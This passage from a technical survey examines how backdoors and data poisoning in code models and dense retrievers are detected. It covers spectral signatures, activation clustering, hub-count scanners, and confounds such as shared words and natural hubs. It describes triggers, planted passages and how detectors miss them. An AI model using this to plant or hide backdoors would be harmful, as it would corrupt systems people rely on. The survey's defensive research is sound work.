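| Names | 2 | 97.8% | 97.2% | 28.4% |
| Names | 3 | 96.2% | 97.7% | 40.5% |

In code search, spectral recall for CodeBERT never exceeded 17.5%, although some of those attacks also inserted unused code and poisoned a similar share of the data. The most likely reason for the difference is the training target. Training a model to write the same sentence for every poisoned function encourages the model to represent those functions similarly, whereas in code search each poisoned snippet still has to match its own query. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because Yang and colleagues ran the test on CodeBERT's output at all 256 token positions, which may preserve traces of a trigger that a single vector would lose.

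The test could fail abruptly when the poisoned share was lower. With varied triggers in the summary task, recall fell from 92.7% at a 1% share to zero at 0.5%, which fits the variance condition.

Activation clustering did much worse on the same model. In the summary task with 5% of the data poisoned and varied triggers, the smaller cluster contained 42% of the data, and 12.25% of that cluster was poisoned. It therefore held practically all the poison, but also about 39% of the clean examples. With fixed triggers, the smaller cluster contained no poison. K-means had put the poisoned functions on one side of a split that mostly reflected something else. A similar split may explain Li, Lin and colleagues' high clustering recall for planted code.

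### What better settings can achieve

Le and colleagues tested whether the usual settings of the spectral test suit code models. Most earlier studies had copied Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's ten singular vectors and removal rule. Le and colleagues varied three settings:

- the number of singular vectors (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50)
- the model that supplies the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5)
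- the fraction of the data removed (10% or 15%)

They tried all 28 combinations against fixed, varied and adaptive triggers at three poisoning rates, for a total of 252 experiments. Every poisoned function had the same false summary. The table shows attack success after filtering and retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned share | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
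| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Varied | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Varied | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Varied | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues report that tuning reduces attack success by an average of 41.67 percentage points in the six cases where they consider the usual settings suboptimal. In one of these six, attack success was zero with or without tuning. Over all nine cases, the average reduction is 27.8 points. These gains are an upper limit, because they picked the best settings after measuring attack success for each combination, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

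The usual settings fail against fixed and varied triggers at a 5% share here, whereas Yang and colleagues reported that filtering cut the success rate of the same two types of trigger to 8–10% in CodeBERT. The results differ partly because they also filtered the test inputs and counted every triggered input that the filter blocked as a failed attack.

The number of vectors mattered most when poison was rare.

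| Poisoned share | Average attack success, 1–3 vectors | Average attack success, 10–50 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

As the variance condition suggests, the direction that reveals rare poison may rank well below the first few. The large improvement at 1% also depended on removing 10% or 15% of the data, at least ten times the amount of poison. Le and colleagues conclude that fewer vectors work better when more of the data is poisoned, but the evidence is weak because the differences at 5% and 10% are smaller than the margins of error.

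Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered average attack success from 78.4% to 67.3%, with little effect on summary quality. Neither CodeBERT nor CodeT5 clearly gave better representations. Text length may explain some of the errors. With CodeBERT, the adaptively poisoned functions that the test missed were longer than those it caught, but with CodeT5 they were shorter.

A smaller trial tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer language model, at a 1% share. Using 50 vectors instead of 10 halved the success rates of the adaptive and varied triggers, to 12.5% and 50% respectively, but the fixed trigger still worked every time.

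### Judging a filter without retraining

Retraining a model for every combination of settings takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use recall to choose between them. But recall doesn't measure how much poison is left. In one of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's experiments, the test removed 96.0% of the poison, yet the backdoor still worked on 31.6% of triggered functions after retraining.

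Le and colleagues propose negative predictive value (NPV), the fraction of the remaining examples that are clean. If $R$ is the recall, ε the poisoned share and $r$ the fraction of the data removed, then

$$\text{NPV}=1-\frac{\varepsilon(1-R)}{1-r}$$

If a defence has 90% recall and removes 15% of the data, its NPV is 99.9% when 1% of the data is poisoned but 98.8% when 10% is, because ten times as much poison remains. Across all the experiments, NPV had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the defence's success, compared with 0.31 for recall.

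NPV's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. For a given poisoned share and removal percentage, NPV rises steadily with recall, so both measures rank the settings identically. Much of the difference comes from comparing experiments with different poisoned shares, because NPV is higher at low shares even if the test does no better than chance. At a 1% share, the correlations were almost equal (0.87 and 0.86). In the Qwen trial, attack success with the varied trigger fell from 100% to 50% while NPV stayed at 99.9568%.

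Like recall, NPV requires knowing which examples are poisoned. It can help researchers compare settings, and it can help defenders who plant their own test poison, but it can't show whether a real dataset is clean after filtering.

### Poison without a trigger

CodeBERT's representations don't always reveal poisoned data, even when the model is trained without a contrastive objective. Improta (*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, 2025) trained CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5 to write Python code from descriptions. The attacker left the descriptions unchanged and replaced secure code with vulnerable code that did the same job.

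The spectral test flagged about 10% of the data even when none of it was poisoned. When 5% was poisoned, recall was 28% for CodeT5+ and 10% for CodeBERT, which is no better than chance. When 20% was poisoned, CodeBERT's recall fell to 2%. The spectral test's best F1 for any model was 0.34, with 20% poisoned, where flagging every example would give 0.33. Activation clustering reached an F1 of at most 0.40, and with one combination of methods it flagged 61% of a clean dataset.

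The encoder reads only the description, which contains no trigger, so its output should differ little for poisoned examples. Improta also doesn't report how often the models learned to write vulnerable code. Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known security flaws, did better, with an F1 of 0.70 at a 20% share. The equivalent attack on a retriever would pair an ordinary query with an unsuitable passage. Neither text would look unusual by itself, so a defender would have to check whether the passage suits the query.

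### Settings that don't require the poisoned share

A defender rarely knows how much of the data is poisoned. They can still fix most settings in advance, but some need clean data or labels.

| Setting | How to choose it without the poisoned share |
|---|---|
| Layer | Combine several layers, using clean examples to put their scores on one scale |
| Number of singular vectors | Fix it in advance, although the best number depends on the share |
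| Fraction removed | Decide how much clean data is expendable |
| Alarm threshold | Set the false-positive rate on clean examples |
| Cluster to keep | Keep the largest for each label, if the data have labels |

Ten or more vectors is a reasonable default for the spectral test. In Le and colleagues' experiments, using that many helped greatly at a 1% share and did little harm at higher shares. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, however, extra vectors lowered recall for adaptive triggers in the summary task.

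Removing a fixed 15% of the data avoids having to guess how much of it is poisoned, but if only 1% is, at least 93% of the removed examples would be clean. That may be acceptable for training data, but a search service could not block 15% of its queries or delete 15% of its collection to remove a few poisoned texts.

Le and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate whether the poisoned share is high. If the test data come from the same poisoned source as the training data, a backdoored model will score unusually well on them because it has learned to produce the false outputs they contain. With 10% poisoning, the summary quality score rose from 17.7 to about 26, but with 1% it stayed between 17.4 and 19.5, so a normal score doesn't rule out a low poisoned share.

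## Could the tests be detecting shared words instead of a backdoor?

Shared words could explain at least part of the separation that Xu and colleagues measured, and no published result rules this out. Their trigger is an ordinary word, "author". Questions that contain it tend to be about books and writers, so a retriever without a backdoor might also place them close together. In that case, a test that flags these questions would be detecting the shared word or topic rather than a backdoor.

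*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no detector can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one attack on an image classifier, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to a picture from another class could then make the classifier label it as a cat. Some natural features work as triggers without any tampering with the training data. In CIFAR-10, adding antlers to other images makes classifiers more likely to label them as deer. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that poisoned examples separate from clean ones in the network's representations, but natural groups can separate too.

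### Questions about authors

"Who is the author of …?" is a common type of question, and Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) include it among the templates they use to test retrievers in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. Besides activating the backdoor, Xu and colleagues' triggered questions therefore differ from the others in wording and probably in subject.

None of their published detection results comes from a clean retriever. They gave clean retrievers 90 questions containing "author", but only to measure answer quality.

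A researcher could supply the missing control by running both tests on a clean retriever with the same questions and the same 200 random samples. If the spectral test's AUROC on TriviaQA were again about 44 points from chance, the original result would be no evidence that the backdoor causes the separation. If the AUROC were about 9 points from chance, as random scores would give, the backdoor would account for nearly all of the original separation.

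One result suggests that shared words don't fully explain the separation. To hide their backdoor, Xu and colleagues briefly trained the retriever to link a second trigger to wrong passages, then trained it to undo the link. The original backdoor still worked and the questions were the same, but the spectral test's distance from chance on TriviaQA fell from 44.29 to 16.10, so the separation must also depend on the encoder. However, the extra training may also have changed how the retriever represents ordinary questions about authors, so this result cannot replace a clean control.

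### Clean retrievers favour matching words

Fayyaz and colleagues measured how much retrievers prefer exact word matches. They used facts from Wikipedia articles about people, places and things with more than one name. For each of 250 questions, they compared two versions of a document that contained the answer, one with the shortest name and one with the longest. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", one version calls the architect "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun". A retriever that matched only by meaning would give both versions about the same score.

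The reported paired t-statistic is the average difference in score divided by its standard error. A value above 1.97 is statistically significant here.

| Name in the question | Version that scored higher | t-statistic across six retrievers |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Short name | 13.3–17.2 |
| Long | Long name | 19.2–21.9 |

All six retrievers preferred the document whose name matched the question, so a general preference for short or long names can't explain the result. Even the smallest average preference was 0.84 standard deviations of the score differences (13.3 divided by the square root of 250). The six included Contriever, one of the two retrievers that Xu and colleagues attacked.

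In a harder test, one document repeated the name from the question but lacked the answer, and the other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The same six retrievers preferred the document with the answer for only 0.4–2.4% of questions. The document without the answer also benefited from their preference for short documents and early mentions, so this test doesn't measure the effect of shared words alone.

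Some features inside clean retrievers respond to single words. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on several retrievers, including Contriever. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 32,768. About a third of the features responded to a particular word regardless of context. One responded to "bridge" in the names of different bridges. A clean encoder could have a similar feature for "author". With mean pooling, its effect would probably be stronger in a short question than in a long passage, because the encoder averages over fewer tokens.

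Ordinary contrastive training can produce features tied to shared words. According to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), any feature that helps predict which passages are correct matches can contribute to the score and appear as a component of the embedding. A trigger gets its own direction in the same way. If clean questions containing "author" usually match passages about books, training could create a direction for authorship without an attacker.

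A word can also affect the score without appearing in the question. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared passages that differed only in the answer they named. In eight clean retrievers, including E5 and Contriever, passages scored higher if they named an answer that was likely according to the model. This held even when the passage stated the wrong relation between the question's subject and the answer.

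### How much shared wording matters depends on the encoder

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether embedding models place a text closer to its paraphrase than to a text with similar words but a different meaning. Two models almost always did so for texts like "Justin Fleming was originally from", which they placed closer to "Justin Fleming was native to" than to "Andrew Durante is originally from". They did much worse when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as "open pizza boxes" becoming "closed pizza boxes".

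By the same pattern, "Who is the author of *Emma*?" should be closer to "Who wrote *Emma*?" than to "Who is the author of *Dracula*?" But questions about authors don't have to be one another's nearest neighbours for the spectral test to flag them. A small shift that they all share may be enough if it lies along the top direction.

Other encoders gave shared words more weight. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) used 875 sets of three opinions. In 70–95% of cases, three encoders placed an opinion closer to one that took the opposite side in the same words than to one that agreed in different words. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) compared more than 25 embedding models. The best model was 73.9% accurate overall, but 57.2% accurate when the wrong text was worded almost like the original.

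Training can weaken this effect. In all 24 comparisons in *RATIO* (2026), a study of scientific search, fine-tuning a BERT-family retriever reduced the number of words its top results shared with the query. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) found that shared words mattered less to more capable encoders on one collection of Arabic poetry, but not on another. A clean control for Xu and colleagues' results should therefore use the same encoder they attacked.

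### Clean pairs that both tests could flag

Suppose 100 of 1,000 clean training pairs come from a library catalogue. Every catalogue query has the form "Who is the author of the monograph …?", and every matching passage begins "Catalogue record: author of monograph". The word "monograph" appears nowhere else in the data. Assume the average cosine similarity is 0.6 between catalogue queries, 0.1 between other queries, and 0.1 between the two groups.

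The squared gap between the two groups' means is about 0.6 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.5. With a 10% share, the catalogue adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.045, to the variance. The largest top-direction variance among the four encoders examined earlier was 0.036, so the new top direction would have to point at least partly along the gap. If it pointed exactly along the gap, the catalogue queries' mean would lie 0.64 from the overall mean, and the other queries' mean would lie 0.07 from it. The squares of these distances are 0.405 and 0.005, so the catalogue queries would get the highest spectral scores.

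K-means would probably isolate the same queries. Separating them would reduce the variance by 0.045, compared with 0.023 for cutting a bell-shaped spread in half along a direction with a variance of 0.036. A defender who removed the smaller cluster, or the 150 queries with the highest spectral scores, would delete most of the catalogue without finding any poison. Scanning the passages could give the same result, because they all share an opening line. Filters that look for examples whose training loss falls quickly might also flag the catalogue, since the rare word makes the right passage easy to identify.

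The catalogue could still be a weakness. A spam page that began with the same line might rank highly for these queries, just as antlers can cause a classifier to label an image as a deer. The tests would then have found something an attacker could exploit, even though nobody had tampered with the training data.

Attackers can also choose triggers that resemble natural features. In their code search attack, Sun and colleagues looked for endings that were already common in code matching the target word but less common in code for other frequent query words. For "file", one such ending was "rb", which Python programs use to open a binary file for reading. They added each ending to snippets that ranked halfway down the results. On average, random endings raised the snippets to the top 44.9%, while the chosen endings raised them to the top 21.3%. A detector that found the feature behind the "rb"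 trigger could also flag clean code that reads files.

### Controls that separate the two explanations

Three comparisons can help to distinguish the effect of a word from that of a backdoor.

| Comparison | If shared words cause the separation | If the backdoor causes it |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions in a clean encoder | Separation is about as strong | Separation is much weaker |
| Questions with a similar word that isn't a trigger, such as "composer" | They stand apart about as much as "author" questions | They stand apart less |
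| Copies of a question with and without the trigger | The trigger moves the embedding about as far in a clean encoder | The trigger moves it much farther in the backdoored encoder |

The clean encoder should have the same training history as the backdoored one, apart from the poison, because other differences in training can cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that looks for backdoors in the weights of language models. The test wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. With the weight changes rescaled, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that experiment. For Xu and colleagues' study, the closest control would be E5 fine-tuned on the same 27,500 clean examples without the poisoned ones. Several such encoders would be better than one,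 since Tamang's image networks sometimes raised false alarms when only the random seed differed.

A clean control also needs enough examples. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports low false-positive rates on clean models, but it measures them on only 50 prompts per setting. A 5% rate would be two or three false alarms.

Questions used to compare the trigger with other words should be similar in form to those with the trigger and about as common. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) made a similar comparison in eight backdoored language models. In every model, the detector scored the trigger higher than closely related topics, but some of those topics also scored very high. In a retriever, "writer" might likewise partly activate a backdoor tied to "author". "Composer" or "director" would be safer because they occur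 in similar questions but are further from "author" in meaning.

Comparing copies of the same question keeps the topic constant. Zhao and colleagues used such copies with both the clean and the backdoored BERT in the comparison described earlier. Xu and colleagues inserted "author" into copies of questions to test their attacks, but they ran the detectors only on unmodified questions.

Natural questions are harder to interpret because their wording and topics vary together. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) measured differences in retrieval scores between groups of queries, then controlled statistically for shared words. After this adjustment, the differences remained significant for every retriever on synthetic queries with controlled content, but were no longer significant for BGE and Qwen3 on natural Reddit queries.

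Inserting a word can also make a question ungrammatical, which may move its embedding whatever the word is. Inserting a matched word in the same place controls for this. Let $S_b(w)$ be the average squared distance that inserting the word $w$ moves a question's embedding in the backdoored encoder, and $S_0(w)$ the same distance in the clean one. For a trigger $t$ and a matched word $m$, the movement specific to the backdoor is

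$$\left[S_b(t)-S_b(m)\right]-\left[S_0(t)-S_0(m)\right]$$

Suppose "author" moves questions by 0.90 in the backdoored encoder and 0.25 in the clean one, while "composer" moves them by 0.20 in both. The gap between the two words is 0.70 in the backdoored encoder and 0.05 in the clean one. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives 0.65, so the backdoor accounts for most of the 0.90 movement. If each word had the same effect in both encoders, the result would be zero.

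Two of the other detectors that Xu and colleagues tested, Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO, include part of this comparison. They search for an artificial word vector that moves embeddings far in the backdoored retriever but less in a clean one. They then score each question by how closely any of its words resembles that vector. Neural Cleanse averaged an AUROC of 90.15 on TriviaQA, which suggests that the backdoored retriever responds unusually strongly to "author". But because these scores depend on the words in the question, they don't show whether the spectral test's top direction comes from the backdoor or from an ordinary difference between questions.

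## Why do natural hubs cause false alarms?

Hubness, like shared words, is a harmless reason why clean texts can resemble poisoned ones. In most collections, a few texts are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries, although nobody planted them. A passage that an attacker plants to surface for many queries behaves the same way, so detectors that count how often a text appears in search results also flag natural hubs. Spectral signatures and activation clustering do not count appearances, and the geometry suggests that most of their false alarms would come from texts that are not hubs.

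### Counting hubs

*Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) defines a text's hub count over a set of $n$ queries as

$$N_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{i,k}(x)$$

where $p_{i,k}(x)$ is 1 if text $x$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of query $i$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose four queries search five passages, A to E, and $k$ is 2. The first query returns A and B, the second A and C, the third A and D, and the fourth B and A. Passage A then has a count of 4, B has 2, C and D have 1 each, and E has 0. The counts always add up to $k$ times the number of queries, which is 8 here, so a hub takes places that other passages would otherwise fill.

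Researchers often summarise the counts by their skewness, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and rises when a few texts have very high counts. It is 0.75 in this example. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a skewness of 71.3 for a contrastively trained encoder of the BERT type, using 6,980 queries, 100,000 web passages and a $k$ of 10. In that test, 74.3% of the passages appeared in no query's results. The queries returned only 69,800 results in total, so some passages had to be left out, but choosing passages at random would have left out only about 50%. Part of the difference may come from the queries, which need not cover every topic in the collection.

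### Why hubs lie near the centre

The average similarity between a text and a set of queries is the dot product of the text's vector with the mean query vector:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}=\bar{\mathbf{q}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

Among texts whose embeddings have unit length, the one closest in direction to the mean query embedding has the highest average similarity to queries. That alone doesn't make it a hub. Similarly, a town in the middle of a country has the shortest average distance to all the others, but it is the nearest neighbour only of the towns around it.

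Whether natural hubs appear depends on the number of dimensions. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points from a bell-shaped distribution and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of the others.

| Dimensions | Skewness of the counts | Rank correlation between count and distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
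| 20 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

Points near the mean had much higher counts than the rest in 20 or more dimensions, but a point's position had almost no effect on its count in three. With many dimensions, distances between points become nearly equal, so being slightly closer to the others is enough to put a point on many lists. In 100 dimensions, two random points are typically 14.1 apart, with a standard deviation of only 1.0. A point two standard deviations closer to the mean than usual is about 1.0 closer to the other points on average. By a rough calculation, it is about 30 times as likely as a point at the usual distance from the mean to be among a typical point's five nearest neighbours.

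Real data usually form groups, and hubs tend to lie near the centre of their own group. Radovanović and colleagues found that, in most of the 50 real datasets they studied, how often a point appeared among other points' nearest neighbours was more closely related to its distance from the nearest group's centre than to its distance from the overall mean.

Hubs of this kind would disappear if every text were equally far from the mean. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) scaled random data from a bell-shaped distribution to unit length, and the skewness fell from 11.62 to 0.37 in the highest dimension they tried. That data had a mean near zero, but scaling does not have the same effect on embeddings that lie in a narrow cone, because some remain closer to the shared mean than others.

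Nielsen and Hansen also measured hubness in four widely used sentence encoders. The skewness was 6.6–11.5 on posts from 20 online newsgroups but only about 2 on news articles and on questions from Yahoo Answers, so the collection mattered more than the encoder. Some of the newsgroup hubs contained no text. In one case, 10 of 268 blank posts were each among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 100 other posts, while 252 were not among any other post's. The blank posts probably all had the same embedding. If so, wherever blank posts were the nearest neighbours, ten of them would have filled all ten places.

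Hubness can also depend on the encoder. On a small set of descriptions of piano performances, *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) found clear hubness with several encoders but much less with BGE.

### Why a planted passage resembles a natural hub

An attacker who wants one document to be retrieved for many unrelated queries needs it to have a high average similarity to those queries. Its vector should therefore point towards the mean query, and natural hubs also arise in that direction.

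Natural hubs differ from planted ones mainly in how many queries they surface for. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) studied searches for images by caption in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. The largest natural hub was the top result for 102 of 25,000 captions, while a single planted image was the top result for more than 21,000. A detector could separate them easily. A planted document that targets a single topic is harder to tell apart from a natural hub because it surfaces for far fewer queries.

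### Which clean texts would the two tests flag?

A text's spectral signature score is its squared distance from the mean along the top direction $\mathbf{v}$. This can't be larger than its squared distance from the mean in all directions together:

$$\left((\mathbf{r}_i-\bar{\mathbf{r}})^{\top}\mathbf{v}\right)^2\leq\|\mathbf{r}_i-\bar{\mathbf{r}}\|^2$$

A hub near the mean therefore tends to get a low score. The texts at risk of a false alarm are those that few or no queries return, which Radovanović and colleagues call antihubs. Antihubs lie far from the mean, but they get a high score only if they are far from it in the direction the score measures, as three invented texts show.

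| Text | Distance from the mean | Distance along the top direction | Spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Antihub in another direction | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Antihub along the top direction | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

For example, if the top direction separates two languages, the third text might be in the rarer one. The neighbour-distance scores that Huang and colleagues used on captioned images would be less selective. They could flag antihubs in any direction, since Radovanović and colleagues found that texts and other items with low hub counts tend to be far from their $k$-th nearest neighbour.

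Activation clustering should also not flag hubs near the overall mean. When k-means splits the texts into two clusters of unequal size, the overall mean is closer to the centre of the larger cluster. A text at the mean therefore falls into that cluster, which the test treats as clean.

Hubs near the centre of a small group are an exception. They get high scores if the group lies far from the overall mean along the top direction, like the library-catalogue queries in the earlier example. Most other texts in the group would score highly too, so their shared topic or wording would cause the alarm, not their hub counts.

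Retrievers that use the plain dot product are another exception, because a long vector can score highly even if its direction only roughly matches the query's. *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search* (2019) examined a search method that moves from neighbour to neighbour. On four datasets, the longest 5% of vectors accounted for 81–100% of the method's similarity calculations. Hubs of this kind may lie far from the mean and get high spectral scores.

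Planted passages can also have unusually long vectors, as *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found in Contriever. Limiting the length of all passage vectors reduced the attack's success from 99.4% to 0.6%, but also lowered retrieval accuracy from 56.7% to 53.4%.

Nobody appears to have measured how hub counts relate to spectral scores in a text retriever. Xu and colleagues computed spectral scores only for queries, but the hubs that matter for search are passages. A researcher could compute the hub count and spectral score of every passage in a clean collection, then check how many of the most frequent hubs and of the antihubs each test would flag.

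### A hub detector that flags 86% of natural hubs

Pathak and Sharma screen each new document before it enters a collection. They keep a fixed set of 5,571 "sentinel" queries, made up of half the real questions on each topic and the centres of 500 topic clusters. A document's hub score is the share of sentinels whose top ten results it would enter. Their main experiment used the BGE-large encoder and a collection of 100,000 documents on finance, medicine and science.

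The threshold was set so that the test would flag 1% of a separate sample of random documents. The resulting threshold was a hub score of 0.07%, or about four sentinel queries, compared with an average of 0.6 per document.

In their main attacks, Pathak and Sharma chose the planted documents' vectors directly instead of writing texts that would produce them. The test caught all 24 planted documents that targeted every topic and all 40 in the main version of an attack on single topics. It also flagged most of the natural hubs, which they define as the 1% of documents that the queries return most often.

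| Clean documents | Number tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hubs | 1,000 | 86.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1,500 | 1.1% |
| Random documents | 2,000 | 1.2% |
| Simple English Wikipedia passages | 1,500 | 0% |

The result was similar on a second collection of 100,000 documents from the general web, where the test flagged 94% of natural hubs and 0.9% of overviews. Broad subject matter therefore does not make a document a hub. In the first collection, hub scores barely separated overviews from random documents, with an AUROC of 51.8.

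The test flags 86% of natural hubs, which is not very surprising because natural hubs are by definition the top 1% of documents on one hub count, and the test flags roughly the top 1% on a very similar one. Its false-positive rate across all clean documents is only 1.2%. Extrapolated to the whole collection, that is about 1,200 documents, of which some 860 would be natural hubs. However, searches return natural hubs more often than other documents, so blocking them would affect more users than blocking the same number of random documents.

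Judging by Pathak and Sharma's measurements, a higher threshold on the hub score would probably help separate natural hubs from planted ones, though they conclude that the score alone can't do so at any threshold. The median natural hub scored 0.11%, and 99% of natural hubs scored 0.29% or less, while most of the planted documents scored far higher. The table shows what happened as attackers targeting single topics put more effort into keeping their documents out of other topics' results.

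| Average hub score | Share of the target topic's queries reached | Caught at the 0.07% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 21.1% | 93% | 100% |
| 6.6% (main version) | 59% | 100% |
| 1.1% | 25% | 92.5% |
| Below 0.05% | 7% | 35.5% |

A threshold of 0.5% would leave at least 99% of the natural hubs unflagged and should still catch most planted documents like those in the first two rows. It would probably miss more of those in the third row, some of which already scored below 0.07%. Pathak and Sharma do not report recall at a higher threshold.

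The test's recall fell to an average of 91% over five runs, and to 79% in the worst run, when the planted documents had to be actual texts. With the encoder E5-large, the test caught 58% of the documents that targeted single topics, compared with 100% for each of the other four encoders. Pathak and Sharma point out that E5's embeddings form the narrowest cone of the five, but this can't be the whole explanation, because GTE-large was almost as narrow (0.952 to E5's 0.961 on their scale) and the test caught every such document there. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) found an E5 model easier to attack with planted passages than MiniLM, so the test may be least reliable on the encoders that are most vulnerable.

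Hub counts can also miss a backdoor's planted passages, because these are retrieved only when a query contains the trigger. Xu and colleagues' targeted retriever returned the article on Pavia Cathedral whenever a query contained "author". If 0.8% of the sentinel queries contained that word, the same share as in their TriviaQA questions, the article's hub score would be at least 0.8%, well above the threshold. If only one sentinel query in 10,000 contained the trigger, the backdoor would add 0.01% to the score.

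### The Adversarial Hubness Detector

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source scanner from Cisco. The scanner runs up to 10,000 sample queries against an existing collection and counts how often each item is among the 20 nearest neighbours, giving more weight to higher positions. It then measures how far each count lies above the median, relative to the usual deviation from the median. Two further scores measure whether an item appears for queries on many topics and whether it still appears after small random changes to the queries.

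The headline result is 90% recall when the scanner flags 0.2% of items. It comes from two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs. The ten highest-scoring items included nine of the ten planted hubs and one false alarm. Flagging 20 items caught all ten hubs, with ten false alarms. In a collection of about 5,000 financial documents, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted ones. The ten-item and five-item lists in these tests were as long as the number of planted items, which a real defender wouldn't know.

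These experiments give no separate results for natural hubs. To see how natural hubs would score, Habler and colleagues scanned a million clean web passages. They found that 99.9% scored no higher than 5.0 and none scored above 10, while planted hubs in the other experiments scored 13–17. They therefore suggest investigating anything above 10. This supports the idea that a high threshold can spare natural hubs, but the planted hubs came from much smaller collections and, in part, from image encoders. Habler and colleagues planted no hubs among the million passages, so the scanner's recall there is unknown.

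A fixed list length handles natural hubs less well than a threshold does. Flagging the top 0.1% of the million clean passages would produce 1,000 false alarms. Hubs can also push planted items off the list. In one experiment, a collection of thousands contained ten planted documents that each targeted a single topic and 15 harmless hubs that surfaced for all kinds of queries. The hubs filled all ten places on the list, so recall was zero. The AUROC was still 99.5 because 15 items are a tiny fraction of the collection. Searching only with queries from the targeted topic recovered all the planted documents, but a defender who didn't know the topic would have to scan every topic and deal with the false alarms from each scan.

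The score for surfacing across topics might help separate natural hubs from planted ones. Planted items that targeted all queries scored 0.92 out of 1, while those that targeted one topic scored 0.06. If natural hubs lie near the centres of their own groups, as Radovanović and colleagues found, they should mostly surface for related queries and score low. The score would then distinguish them from planted items that target all queries, but not from those that target one topic. Habler and colleagues do not report the score for natural hubs.

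Hub counts, unlike the spectral test, work best when planted items are rare. With CodeBERT embeddings of program code, the AUROC was 100 when planted items made up at most 2% of the collection. It was only 76 at 10% and 62 at 30%, because so many planted hubs change what counts as a normal score.

### Can provenance checks resolve the false alarms?

Pathak and Sharma propose checking a flagged document's provenance, which is the record of where it came from and whether the operator trusts that source. This check doesn't depend on the embedding, so it can help distinguish a natural hub in a company's own manual from a planted hub in an anonymous upload, even if their vectors are similar.

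Filtering by provenance alone blocks too many clean documents. If a rule blocks every document from an untrusted source, its false-positive rate equals the share of clean documents that come from untrusted sources. To keep this rate at 1%, the operator must already trust the sources of 99% of clean documents, which is unrealistic for a collection of web pages.

Blocking only hubs from untrusted sources would affect fewer clean documents than blocking every hub. Suppose the hub score flags 1.2% of clean documents, 20% of clean documents come from untrusted sources, and hubs are equally common in trusted and untrusted sources. The combined rule would then block 0.24% of clean documents, or 240 in 100,000 instead of 1,200. It would still block 17% of natural hubs, and someone would have to read those to decide whether they are harmless. Pathak and Sharma did not build or test such a combination.

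The operator would also need reliable records of each document's source. Even then, the combined rule would let through any planted hub that came from a trusted source, such as a company wiki that every employee can edit.
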